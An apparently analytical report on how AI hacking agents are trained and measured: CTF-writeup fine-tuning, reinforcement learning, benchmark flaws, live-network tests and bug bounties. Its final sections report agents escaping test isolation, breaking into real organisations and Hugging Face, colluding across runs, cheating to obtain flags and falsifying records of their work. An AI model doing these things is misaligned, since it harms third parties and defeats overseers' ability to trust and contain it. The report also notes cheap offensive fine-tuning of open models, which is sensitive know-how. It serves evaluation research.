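Zhuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Amazon, tried to do without targets. They collected writeups from CTFtime and discarded those that were very short, had no recognisable flag, or came from competitions used in their tests. This left 6,188 writeups of 4,610 tasks.

They then had two copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 act out each attack. One copy played the competitor and saw only the task description and a list of files. The other, which had the writeup and the flag, played the computer and invented a plausible reply to each command. When the competitor was stuck, the simulated computer could give a short hint. The competitor seldom found the flag without these hints.

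The researchers simulated each attack three times, producing up to 18,564 records. They kept only records that ended with the correct flag, passed several format checks and agreed with the writeup. They also dropped very long records because of limited computing power, which left 9,464. These include mistakes and corrections, but still no attacks that failed completely. The simulated computer may also have given replies that no real computer would give.

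The researchers used the records for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 323 tasks from the three benchmarks, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 23.2% | 27.9% | 4.6 |
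| SWE-agent-LM, 32B | 12.7% | 26.3% | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 10.8% | 16.8% | 6.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7B | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7 |

The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Qwen3-32B solved 71 tasks before the training and 108 after it. Its score rose from 60 to 75 of the 91 tasks in InterCode-CTF, which come from a competition for secondary schools, and from two to seven of the 40 harder tasks in Cybench.

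Zhuo and colleagues describe the trained model as matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is generous, because Claude scored 37.2% without any special training, solving about 12 more tasks than the trained model.

SWE-agent-LM had been trained to repair software, and its smaller version at first scored zero on the CTF tasks because it could not follow the instructions. After the new training, it scored almost the same as the Qwen2.5-Instruct model of equal size, which had started at 10.8%. The gap between the two models before the new training was therefore a poor guide to what they could learn to do. The result also suggests that part of the gain comes from learning to work with the scaffold, since the training records use the format of EnIGMA and the researchers tested the models in an improved version of it.

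More training data improved Qwen3-14B's scores. Trained on records from only a tenth of the tasks, it solved 58.2% of InterCode-CTF, slightly less than before training (60.4%). Trained on all the records, it solved 73.6%. Simulating each attack three times instead of once raised its score on NYU CTF Bench from 5.7% to 9.9%, a gain of about eight tasks, although the extra records came from the same writeups.

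The models in this experiment learned by imitating simulated records and never attacked a target during training. He and colleagues, who call the experiment CyberRL, wrongly cite it as an example of agents that improve through reinforcement learning by capturing real flags. They also give a different gain for Qwen3-32B, 13.1 percentage points, which may come from an earlier version of the experiment's paper.

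### xOffense and practice-machine writeups

The high AutoPenBench score of xOffense also depends on writeups, which are accounts of how people attacked practice machines. Phung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xOffense*, collected writeups for more than 1,000 machines from TryHackMe, HackTheBox and VulnHub, turned them into questions and answers, and added reasoning steps written by a language model. The rest of the training data comes from public security data sets and a collection of instructions called WhiteRabbitNeo, so the often quoted figure of 1,000 walkthroughs describes only part of it.

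They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with a cheap method called LoRA. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the new matrix is:

W′ = W + αAB

Here α is a scaling factor, and A and B are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, together they contain 160,000, or 0.64% as many.

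The trained model solved 24 of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks, compared with ten for the original Qwen3-32B. It solved 18 of the 22 artificial tasks, up from seven, and six of the 11 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, up from three.

Phung and colleagues credit this improvement to the training, but the comparison is somewhat doubtful because they also use "base" for Llama models running without the scaffold of VulnBot, the system from which they developed xOffense. If the untrained Qwen also ran without a scaffold, the 14 extra successes would reflect the scaffold as well as the training.

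The researchers also say that their training data do not overlap with the benchmarks, but they don't describe how they checked. Overlap is a particular concern for their second test, which used six machines from VulnHub, because the training data include writeups of VulnHub machines. On one of the six, WestWild, training raised the share of completed sub-tasks by 63 percentage points. Readers need a list of the machines covered by the writeups to judge whether the model had learned a general skill or the solution to WestWild.

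Direct overlap is less likely for AutoPenBench's artificial tasks because its developers made them themselves. However, these tasks cover standard faults, such as badly configured administrator rights, that also appear on many practice machines. The large gain on them may therefore be a real improvement in skill, but only on familiar exercises.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost of failed attempts

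A model that learns only from writeups sees few examples of what to do after a mistake. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can provide them, because the model attacks a real target and a program checks the outcome. In Pentest-R1, He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 expert walkthroughs and then trained it with reinforcement learning on live CTF tasks. It completed 24.2% of AutoPenBench and 15.0% of Cybench without guiding questions. Performance fell substantially without the reinforcement learning stage, which is good evidence that practice improves on imitation alone.

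The practice stage uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward r, for example one for a captured flag and zero otherwise. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat choices from attempts with a negative one. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, and the advantage of each failure is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

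This explains why long attacks are so hard to learn by practice. If a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail about 17% of the time. If it succeeds in 1%, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the model needs about 100 attempts to get one success. The target also has to return to its original state before each attempt. Resetting it 100 times takes about 17 minutes if each reset takes ten seconds, but 50 hours if the target is a network that takes half an hour to rebuild.

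Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding progress as well as success. PrivEx-LLM, a system for gaining administrator rights on Linux, rewards success, speed and good reconnaissance, and penalises invalid and repeated commands. Two failed attempts can then receive different rewards, so the model can learn from them. A model with four billion parameters trained this way succeeded in 95.8% of cases within 20 rounds. According to He and colleagues, this was close to the result of Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus, at less than a hundredth of the cost.

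They conclude from these experiments that the design of the reward matters more than the size of the model or the source of the examples. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Privilege escalation is a narrow task on one machine, where a program can easily check the outcome and the target is comparatively easy to reset. A good reward may help much less on a network of 20 machines.

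He and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning lets agents discover attacks that no human has documented. Their evidence is that Pentest-R1 learned sequences missing from its human demonstrations. But a sequence missing from 500 walkthroughs could still be familiar to testers, or to the model from its general training. To support the claim, experts would need to search the published literature for these attacks.

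Pentest-R1's result on Cybench is also modest, with six of 40 tasks solved. Zhuo and colleagues report five for an untrained Qwen3-14B and seven for their trained 32-billion-parameter model. The systems ran in different scaffolds, so differences of one or two tasks are almost no evidence of which training method is better.

### Comparing 72.72% with 24.2%

xOffense scored much higher than Pentest-R1 on AutoPenBench, which seems to show that training on more writeups works far better than adding reinforcement learning. Their percentages correspond to 24 and eight of the 33 tasks, so both systems were probably tested on the full benchmark. It is much less clear whether the two teams counted success in the same way.

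xOffense counts a task as complete if the agent compromises the target, for example by obtaining the flag. Phung and colleagues ran each task five times and say they averaged the results. An average over five runs would often be a fraction, such as 4.6 tasks, but they report whole numbers for every category and model. They may instead have counted a task as solved if any of the five runs succeeded, as they did for one of their sub-task scores.

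That would make a large difference, because an agent that succeeded in only 23% of its attempts at every task would solve 73% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, according to the pass@k formula. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the real success rate per run is probably higher than 23%. The sub-task results give some idea of the effect, since xOffense completed 251 sub-tasks at least once but only about 193 in an average run.

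The limits on each run are also hard to compare. Phung and colleagues allowed xOffense "5 steps per task", whereas AutoPenBench's own agent had 30 or 60. Even the easiest access-control task has eight command milestones, so a step in xOffense must mean something different, perhaps a whole round of planning. For Pentest-R1, He and colleagues do not give the number of attempts or the step limit.

xOffense may still be the stronger system, since 16 tasks is a large lead. But it also retrieves advice from a library of attack techniques and divides its work among several agents. The scores can't show how much of the lead comes from its training data. A fair comparison would train the same model on each data set, run both versions in the same scaffold and report the success rate of single attempts.

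The sub-task scores that Phung and colleagues report, 79.17% for xOffense and 69.05% for VulnBot with Llama 3.1, are also hard to compare. The paper's counts imply that the first is a share of 317 sub-tasks and the second a share of 210, so either the two systems had different lists of sub-tasks or the researchers divided the same work more finely for one of them.

### Generated environments and cosmetic variants

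Researchers can also write programs that generate new targets. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) describes such a program, made at the security company Scantist. The program takes the description of a known weakness and builds a small business application around that weakness. It can then add up to five levels of obstacles, such as a login, a business rule or a draft that the agent must prepare before it can reach the weakness.

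Generated tasks can look more varied than they are. If a program turns a faulty hospital application into a faulty bank application by replacing "patient" with "customer", an agent needs the same attack for both. Wan warns that such cosmetic changes inflate apparent diversity, and therefore counts VAST's contents at several levels:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Source records, mostly public security advisories | 37,990 |
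| Weaknesses selected from them | 109 |
| Families of weaknesses | 72, or 62 after merging 11 that share one pattern |
| Application designs | 81 |
| Finished test environments | 1,387 |

VAST's 62 families are a better guide to how many different problems an agent faces than its 1,387 environments or the pool of almost 38,000 records they are based on, though a developer could truthfully advertise the larger numbers. Wan does not claim that even the families are fully independent.

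A code audit also led to the removal of seven application designs that did not run the mechanism they were supposed to test, although the weaknesses behind them had passed the selection rules. One was meant to involve Kerberos, a common login system, but contained no working Kerberos component. For each environment, automatic checks confirm that normal use works, that a sample attack succeeds, that an invalid attack fails and that a repair stops the sample attack. Wan repeated these checks for only 359 of the 1,387 environments. Passing them also doesn't prove that an environment contains the intended flaw, because a simplified imitation might pass too.

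Newly generated environments may also be contaminated. Of the 109 selected weaknesses, 68 come from the public XBOW tasks. VAST changes surface details each time it resets an environment, but an agent might still remember the method, as with new flags.

### An experiment with failed attempts

VAST also tests, on a small scale, whether training on records of mistakes helps. Wan fine-tuned two versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 60 records each. One version's records were all clean solutions, while 40% of the other's showed an agent making an error and recovering from it. He trained each version three times with different random starting points and tested it on 33 environments from families absent from the training data.

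The original model solved none. The version trained on clean solutions solved zero, zero and five, and the version that also saw recoveries solved six, six and two. The averages are 1.7 and 4.7, which fits the idea that records of failure are valuable. But if we picked three of the six results at random, their average would be at least as high as the recovery version's in two of the 20 possible picks, so chance could explain the difference.

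Moreover, every success came from six of the 33 environments, and those six share one design. The experiment shows that a model can learn to recover from errors in one kind of application, but it provides no evidence that this ability carries over to others.

The training was also less complete than intended. Because of a length limit, only nine of the 24 examples of an error and its correction reached the model in full. A larger experiment without this limit could give a clearer answer and would not be expensive, since the model is small.

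### What an attacker could add to an open model

An attacker can train an open-weight model further, so it could later score higher than it did on release. The experiments with Qwen give a rough idea of the resources this takes. Phung and colleagues list a computer with a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, as the hardware for both training and running their model. Their writeups came from public websites. Zhuo and colleagues made their records with another open-weight model and published their code. They acknowledge that their method could make offensive training more accessible.

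These modest resources raised Qwen3-32B's score by 11.4 percentage points on CTF tasks, and perhaps by as much as 42 points on AutoPenBench. Neither figure is an upper limit, because the researchers were trying to build useful agents with limited computing power. A well-funded attacker could use more data, try several training methods and keep the best result.

A government that assesses an open-weight model should therefore fine-tune it before concluding that it is safe to release, or at least add a margin for the gains others could get by fine-tuning it. The margin is hard to choose because these gains vary so much between models and tests. For example, AISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on short hacking tasks applies to the model as released. Specialised training could reduce this lag, but we can't work out by how much from the experiments with Qwen.

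Attackers cannot change the weights of a closed model directly, but they can give it better tools or access to writeups, which can raise its score without any training. An agent described by He and colleagues looks up stored CTF knowledge while it works. This and other changes raised the number of InterCode-CTF tasks it solved from 39 to 73. The survey converts these numbers to 19.5% and 36.5%, as though the benchmark had 200 tasks. It has 100, so the correct percentages are probably 39% and 73%.

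### How the shortage affects measurements of danger

A model may score low because it lacks training rather than because it has reached a limit. The clearest case is the smaller SWE-agent-LM, which scored zero and would have seemed harmless, but solved 46% of InterCode-CTF after fine-tuning. Models can also score low because they lack information. Wan tested three recent models on 30 VAST tasks that required a long invented procedure before the agent could reach the weakness. Together the models succeeded in 12 of 90 attempts when they had only a list of the application's functions, 14 with a general hint, and 76 with a description of the procedure. Most of their failures therefore came from not knowing the procedure rather than from being unable to exploit the weakness.

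Training does not always help, however. Qwen3-32B still failed on 33 of the 40 Cybench tasks after fine-tuning. The model may be unable to do better, or the training data may have been too few or too simple. So although raising a low score shows that a model can do better, a tester who fails to raise it hasn't proved that the model has reached its limit.

The effect of shared writeups on CTF scores is harder to measure. Zhuo and colleagues left the competitions used in their tests out of the training data and still found a substantial gain, so training on writeups can teach a model more than the answers, although part of the gain may come from familiarity with the CTF format. Qwen may also have read writeups of the test tasks in its original training, which would raise its scores both before and after fine-tuning.

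None of these experiments isolates the effect of overlap. Researchers could isolate it by fine-tuning two copies of a model on equal numbers of writeups, with only one set taken from the competitions in the test. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the shared writeups add. Testing both copies on real software would show whether either kind of training is useful outside competitions.

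Differences in scores between kinds of attack could also come from the supply of training data. PrivEx-LLM's developers could easily generate practice tasks for privilege escalation, so its 95.8% score may not mean that models are naturally good at this kind of attack. But privilege escalation has a visible target and an exact success check, which make it easy to solve as well as easy to practise. The available scores can't separate the effect of these features from that of the amount of training data.

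In the xOffense experiments, the trained model solved three of AutoPenBench's four cryptography tasks, while the original model solved none. This is consistent with training data affecting performance, but four tasks are too few to compare one field with another. A better experiment would train a model on the same number of examples from each field and measure how much of the difference between fields remains.

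The most certain effect is statistical. As with the shared attack chains in RangeBench, similar environments make a score less precise than the number of tasks suggests. If n environments come from families of m similar variants each, they contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between an agent's results on two variants from the same family. It is zero if the results are unrelated and one if they are always the same. VAST has 1,387 environments in 62 families, so m is about 22. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the 1,387 environments give about as much information as 119 independent ones. For an agent that solves half of them, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, compared with 2.6 if all the environments were independent. With a ρ of one, they give only as much information as 62 independent environments,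 and the margin is about 12 points.

Variants are still useful for training, since extra simulations of the same writeups clearly helped Qwen3-14B. In a test, they mainly measure how consistently an agent solves the same problem.

### Frontier models without a published data set

The results of the strongest models seem to contradict the claim that a shortage of data holds the field back. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step company network and GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, although no published data set contains enough records of such attacks to explain these successes. Both are general models that can also write software and do research. Even in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not received Zhuo and colleagues' training, solved 43.3% of the CTF tasks they used, far more than the best specialised Qwen model.

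One explanation is that a sufficiently capable model can apply what it has learned from programming and system administration to hacking. The failure of SWE-agent-LM suggests that small models do this badly. If so, the shortage of attack records would matter mostly for small open-weight models, whose developers need specialized data to make up for weaker general skills.

But a company can have data that it does not publish. It can pay experts to record their attacks, build its own practice networks and run millions of attempts. At least one company, OpenAI, considers it worthwhile to specialise a model in security, as it did with GPT-6 Cyber. The success of frontier models therefore shows only that public data are unnecessary, since those models may have been trained on specialised private data.

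If larger models needed special data less, they should gain less from fine-tuning. Qwen3's gains did not decline with size, at 9.9 percentage points with eight billion parameters, 9.0 with 14 billion and 11.4 with 32 billion. Frontier models are probably far larger than any of these, so the pattern may not hold for them. A company could test this by fine-tuning one of its own frontier models on the 9,464 records, and publish the scores from before and after.

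Whether frontier models still need public attack records matters less to testers than to developers. Even if a model no longer needs those records, testers still need environments unfamiliar to it to measure how dangerous it is.

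## Evidence from real networks

A real company's network is unfamiliar to most models, and nobody arranged its weaknesses for a test. It also contains things that ranges leave out. For example, most organisations use cloud services to manage logins, but AISI acknowledged that the Zero Energy range has none, according to Help Net Security. Only experiments on real networks can show whether test scores predict what agents do there, and such experiments are rare.

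### Ten professionals and several agents on one network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues let ten professional testers and several agents attack the live network of a university's computer science department, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. All participants had a student's access rights. The professionals received $2,000 each for about ten hours of work.

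The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version, A1, used GPT-5 throughout. The other, A2, switched between several models for the supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

A live network has no flag to capture, so the researchers gave each valid vulnerability a score:

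score = difficulty of detection + difficulty of exploitation + severity weight

Both difficulties ranged from 1 to 10, and the weight ranged from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. If a participant confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding all of it. A critical flaw with an exploitation difficulty of 8 and another difficulty of 2 earned 18 points if exploited and 8.4 if only confirmed.

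| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS A2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS A1 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

A2's high rank doesn't depend much on the formula. It would still come second if only severity counted, and third if only difficulty did. But each agent ran only once, so A2 might finish several places higher or lower in a second run. According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing an agent's work with a strong professional's. If A1 or A2 used that version, the researchers already knew something about the network when they designed it.

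The agents were much less accurate than the people. Of the professionals' 71 submissions, one was false and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22 findings, of which six were false and one was a duplicate, even though a module had checked them. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the website had only sent it back to the login page.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for A1, which came seventh. A2 cost $59 an hour, and its total was $944, compared with $291 for A1. The figures for A1 and A2 cover only the fees for using the models, not the wages of the researcher who watched the agents at all times or of the IT employee who monitored the network.

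### Laboratory scores and field scores

Lin and colleagues also ran A1 on Cybench, where it solved 48.6% of the tasks. CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, solved 45.9% with the same model. These percentages are consistent with 18 and 17 successes in 37 tasks, a difference of only one task. But on the university network, A1 scored 53.2 and CyAgent scored 19.4.

Persistence may be part of the reason. CyAgent stopped in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS can summarise its progress, clear its memory and continue. An agent has little chance to benefit from this ability in a short puzzle.

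Two other systems with good laboratory results found nothing on the university network. Incalmo, which had succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated networks, got stuck during reconnaissance. MAPTA had solved 76.9% of the XBOW tasks with GPT-5, but with the same model it refused to attack the network. A refusal makes the laboratory score a poor guide to what the system will do for a customer, though it doesn't show a lack of skill.

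The model with the higher CTF score also did no better on the real network. In CyAgent, GPT-5 solved 45.9% of Cybench and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35%, yet each had four valid findings on the network. One run per agent on one network is too little data to calculate how closely the two kinds of score are related. The comparison of A1 and CyAgent is still a clear reason not to choose a scaffold by its CTF score.

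To see why ARTEMIS missed some flaws that people had found, Lin and colleagues chose four of these flaws and gave A1 hints at five levels of detail. A1 made one attempt at each of the 20 combinations of flaw and hint, and found the flaw in eight. Because it found each flaw at least once, they conclude that the agent had trouble recognising weaknesses rather than exploiting them. But the results were erratic. A1 found one flaw when told only which machine to attack, yet missed it when given the most detailed hint.

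Like a cyber range, the live network also lacked a full defense, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

### Scoring without a complete list of flaws

The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which were each found by only one or two people. Others probably remained undiscovered, so the researchers couldn't calculate anyone's recall, the share of all vulnerabilities that a person found.

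The overlap between two testers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. Suppose one tester finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and four are found by both. The second tester found a third of the first tester's flaws, so those 10 may be about a third of all the flaws, for a total of 30. Biologists estimate the size of wild animal populations in the same way. The estimate is usually too low, because both testers tend to notice the same easy flaws.

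In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde and colleagues propose a way to score agents when the list of known flaws is incomplete. Experts first write down the flaws they know about. A language model then compares each of the agent's findings with this list and notes every entry the finding might match. Finally, an algorithm pairs as many findings with entries as possible, using each finding and each entry at most once.

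For example, finding A might match entry 1 or entry 2, while finding B matches only entry 1. The algorithm pairs A with 2 and B with 1, and the agent gets credit for two flaws. This one-to-one pairing prevents an agent from earning extra points by reporting the same flaw repeatedly. But if A and B both describe entry 1 in vague terms, the agent gets credit for entry 2 without having found it.

Findings that match no flaw on the list count as false until an expert has reviewed them. Suppose the list has 20 flaws and an agent submits 13 findings, ten of which match. Its precision, the share of findings that are correct, is 10/13, or 77%, and its recall, the share of listed flaws it found, is 10/20, or 50%. If an expert confirms that two of the three unmatched findings are real, the list grows to 22 flaws. Precision rises to 92% and recall to 55%, although the agent has done nothing new. Conde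 and colleagues therefore recommend updating the list regularly and recalculating all earlier scores.

The protocol was tested on three deliberately vulnerable applications with 108 listed flaws, so despite the paper's title, the results don't come from real companies' systems. Experts listed 20 vulnerabilities in one of the applications, an XBOW task with a single flag. A test that only checks whether the agent captured the flag would ignore any vulnerabilities the agent didn't need to exploit to reach it.

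The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran two specialised agents, Strix and PentAGI, with four models each. No combination of agent and model found every flaw in a single run. Claude Code had the best balance of precision and recall and was the cheapest and fastest, but its precision was only 81%. Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer false reports than Claude Code but missed more flaws.

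Merging three runs nearly doubled the recall of Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its results remained fairly precise. PentAGI with the same model accumulated so many false findings that its merged result scored below its single-run average on a measure that gives extra weight to precision. A company with few staff to check reports might therefore benefit from repeating Strix but not PentAGI.

The language model that matched the findings made about one mistake in a test on 50 expert-labelled findings. But the 25 genuine findings in the test all described different flaws, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method handles duplicates. The list of flaws may also favour current agents, because the experts compiled it partly through repeated experiments. The list omits flaws that neither the agents nor the experts noticed, which makes recall look higher than it is.

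### Bug bounties

On a bug-bounty platform, companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and often pay for valid reports. In June 2025, XBOW announced that its agent had reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, one of these platforms. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the company's own figures for nearly 1,060 submissions:

| Status on HackerOne | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Acknowledged but not resolved | 303 |
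| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, with no repair required | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

XBOW writes in the same article that the companies confirmed every submission, which these figures contradict. The success rate also varies widely depending on how the reports are counted. Resolved reports make up 12% of the 1,044 in the table, and resolved and acknowledged reports together make up 41%. The rate rises to 72% if undecided reports are left out and duplicates also count as successes, since a duplicate usually describes a real flaw that somebody else reported first.

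NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives another count, 285 vulnerabilities, without explaining how it relates to XBOW's figures. It also quotes XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who warns against trusting a language model's claim to have found a vulnerability and recommends fixed checks instead. According to XBOW's article, however, a language model carries out some of the company's checks.

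These rates cover only the reports that XBOW chose to submit. Its software ranked possible targets by features such as their technology and the number of pages the agent could reach, and directed the agent to the most promising ones. XBOW's security staff then reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. XBOW doesn't report how many sites the agent attacked without success or how many findings the staff held back. If they had held back 1,000, for example, the share of the agent's findings that companies resolved or acknowledged would fall from 41% to about 21%.

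The figures are still good evidence that XBOW's agent can find flaws in real websites, since outside companies resolved 130 of the flaws it found. The agent's first place in the ranking is harder to interpret. It can examine thousands of websites at once, so its position probably reflects the scale of its search as well as its skill.

Other researchers cannot repeat a test on a real network, because the network's owner repairs the flaws that participants report. The university in the ARTEMIS study had repaired all of them before Lin and colleagues published their results. If an agent scores lower on that network next year, the agent may be weaker or the network may be safer. The researchers plan to build copies of such networks, which would make the test repeatable but somewhat less realistic.

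### Agents that left their tests

Some evidence from real networks is accidental. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models working on CTF tasks had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

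In July 2026, during an OpenAI test on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, agents got around their isolation, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the benchmark's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

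OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. The two explanations are compatible. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but wrongly believed the program would also check how they got it. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores. METR's conclusion is tentative, because its investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

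On 5 August 2026, AISI and OpenAI both disclosed further agents that had left their test environments (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

### What broken isolation does to a score

Testers calculate most scores as if the runs were independent. If one agent discovers a trick and passes it to 99 others, testers may record 100 successes in 100 runs. The usual 95% confidence interval would be 96% to 100%, but the test contains only one independent discovery. The score also no longer measures what one agent can do alone.

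Broken isolation can also make an agent look weaker. In four of Anthropic's six runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name. A scoring program that checks only for the flag would record a failure, even though the agent had broken into a real database. As with cheating, testers should fix the environment and rerun the task.

Impossible tasks add to the problem. METR explains that in some ExploitGym tasks, nobody can exploit the listed flaw to reach the goal. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 included 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. If all 198 were impossible, an honest agent could score at most 78%. Removing impossible tasks might give agents less reason to look for a way around the test.

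The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. Reviewers who search logs for cheating therefore need a separate record that the agent cannot change.

### Why an incident is not a success rate

Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 it reviewed, but few of the reviewed runs can have involved an attack on a real company. The number that tried and failed is unknown, so these figures don't show how often a Claude model succeeds when it attacks one. In one run, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one, so the victim was hardly a typical company. The models used only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords.

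Incidents can also go unnoticed. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had detected the intrusion. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The count can't show how common such behaviour is, or whether it is increasing, without the number of runs in which it could have occurred and been noticed.

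Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because each model faced a different situation. To measure a success rate, testers would have to choose the targets in advance, get the owners' permission and record every attempt, including failures.
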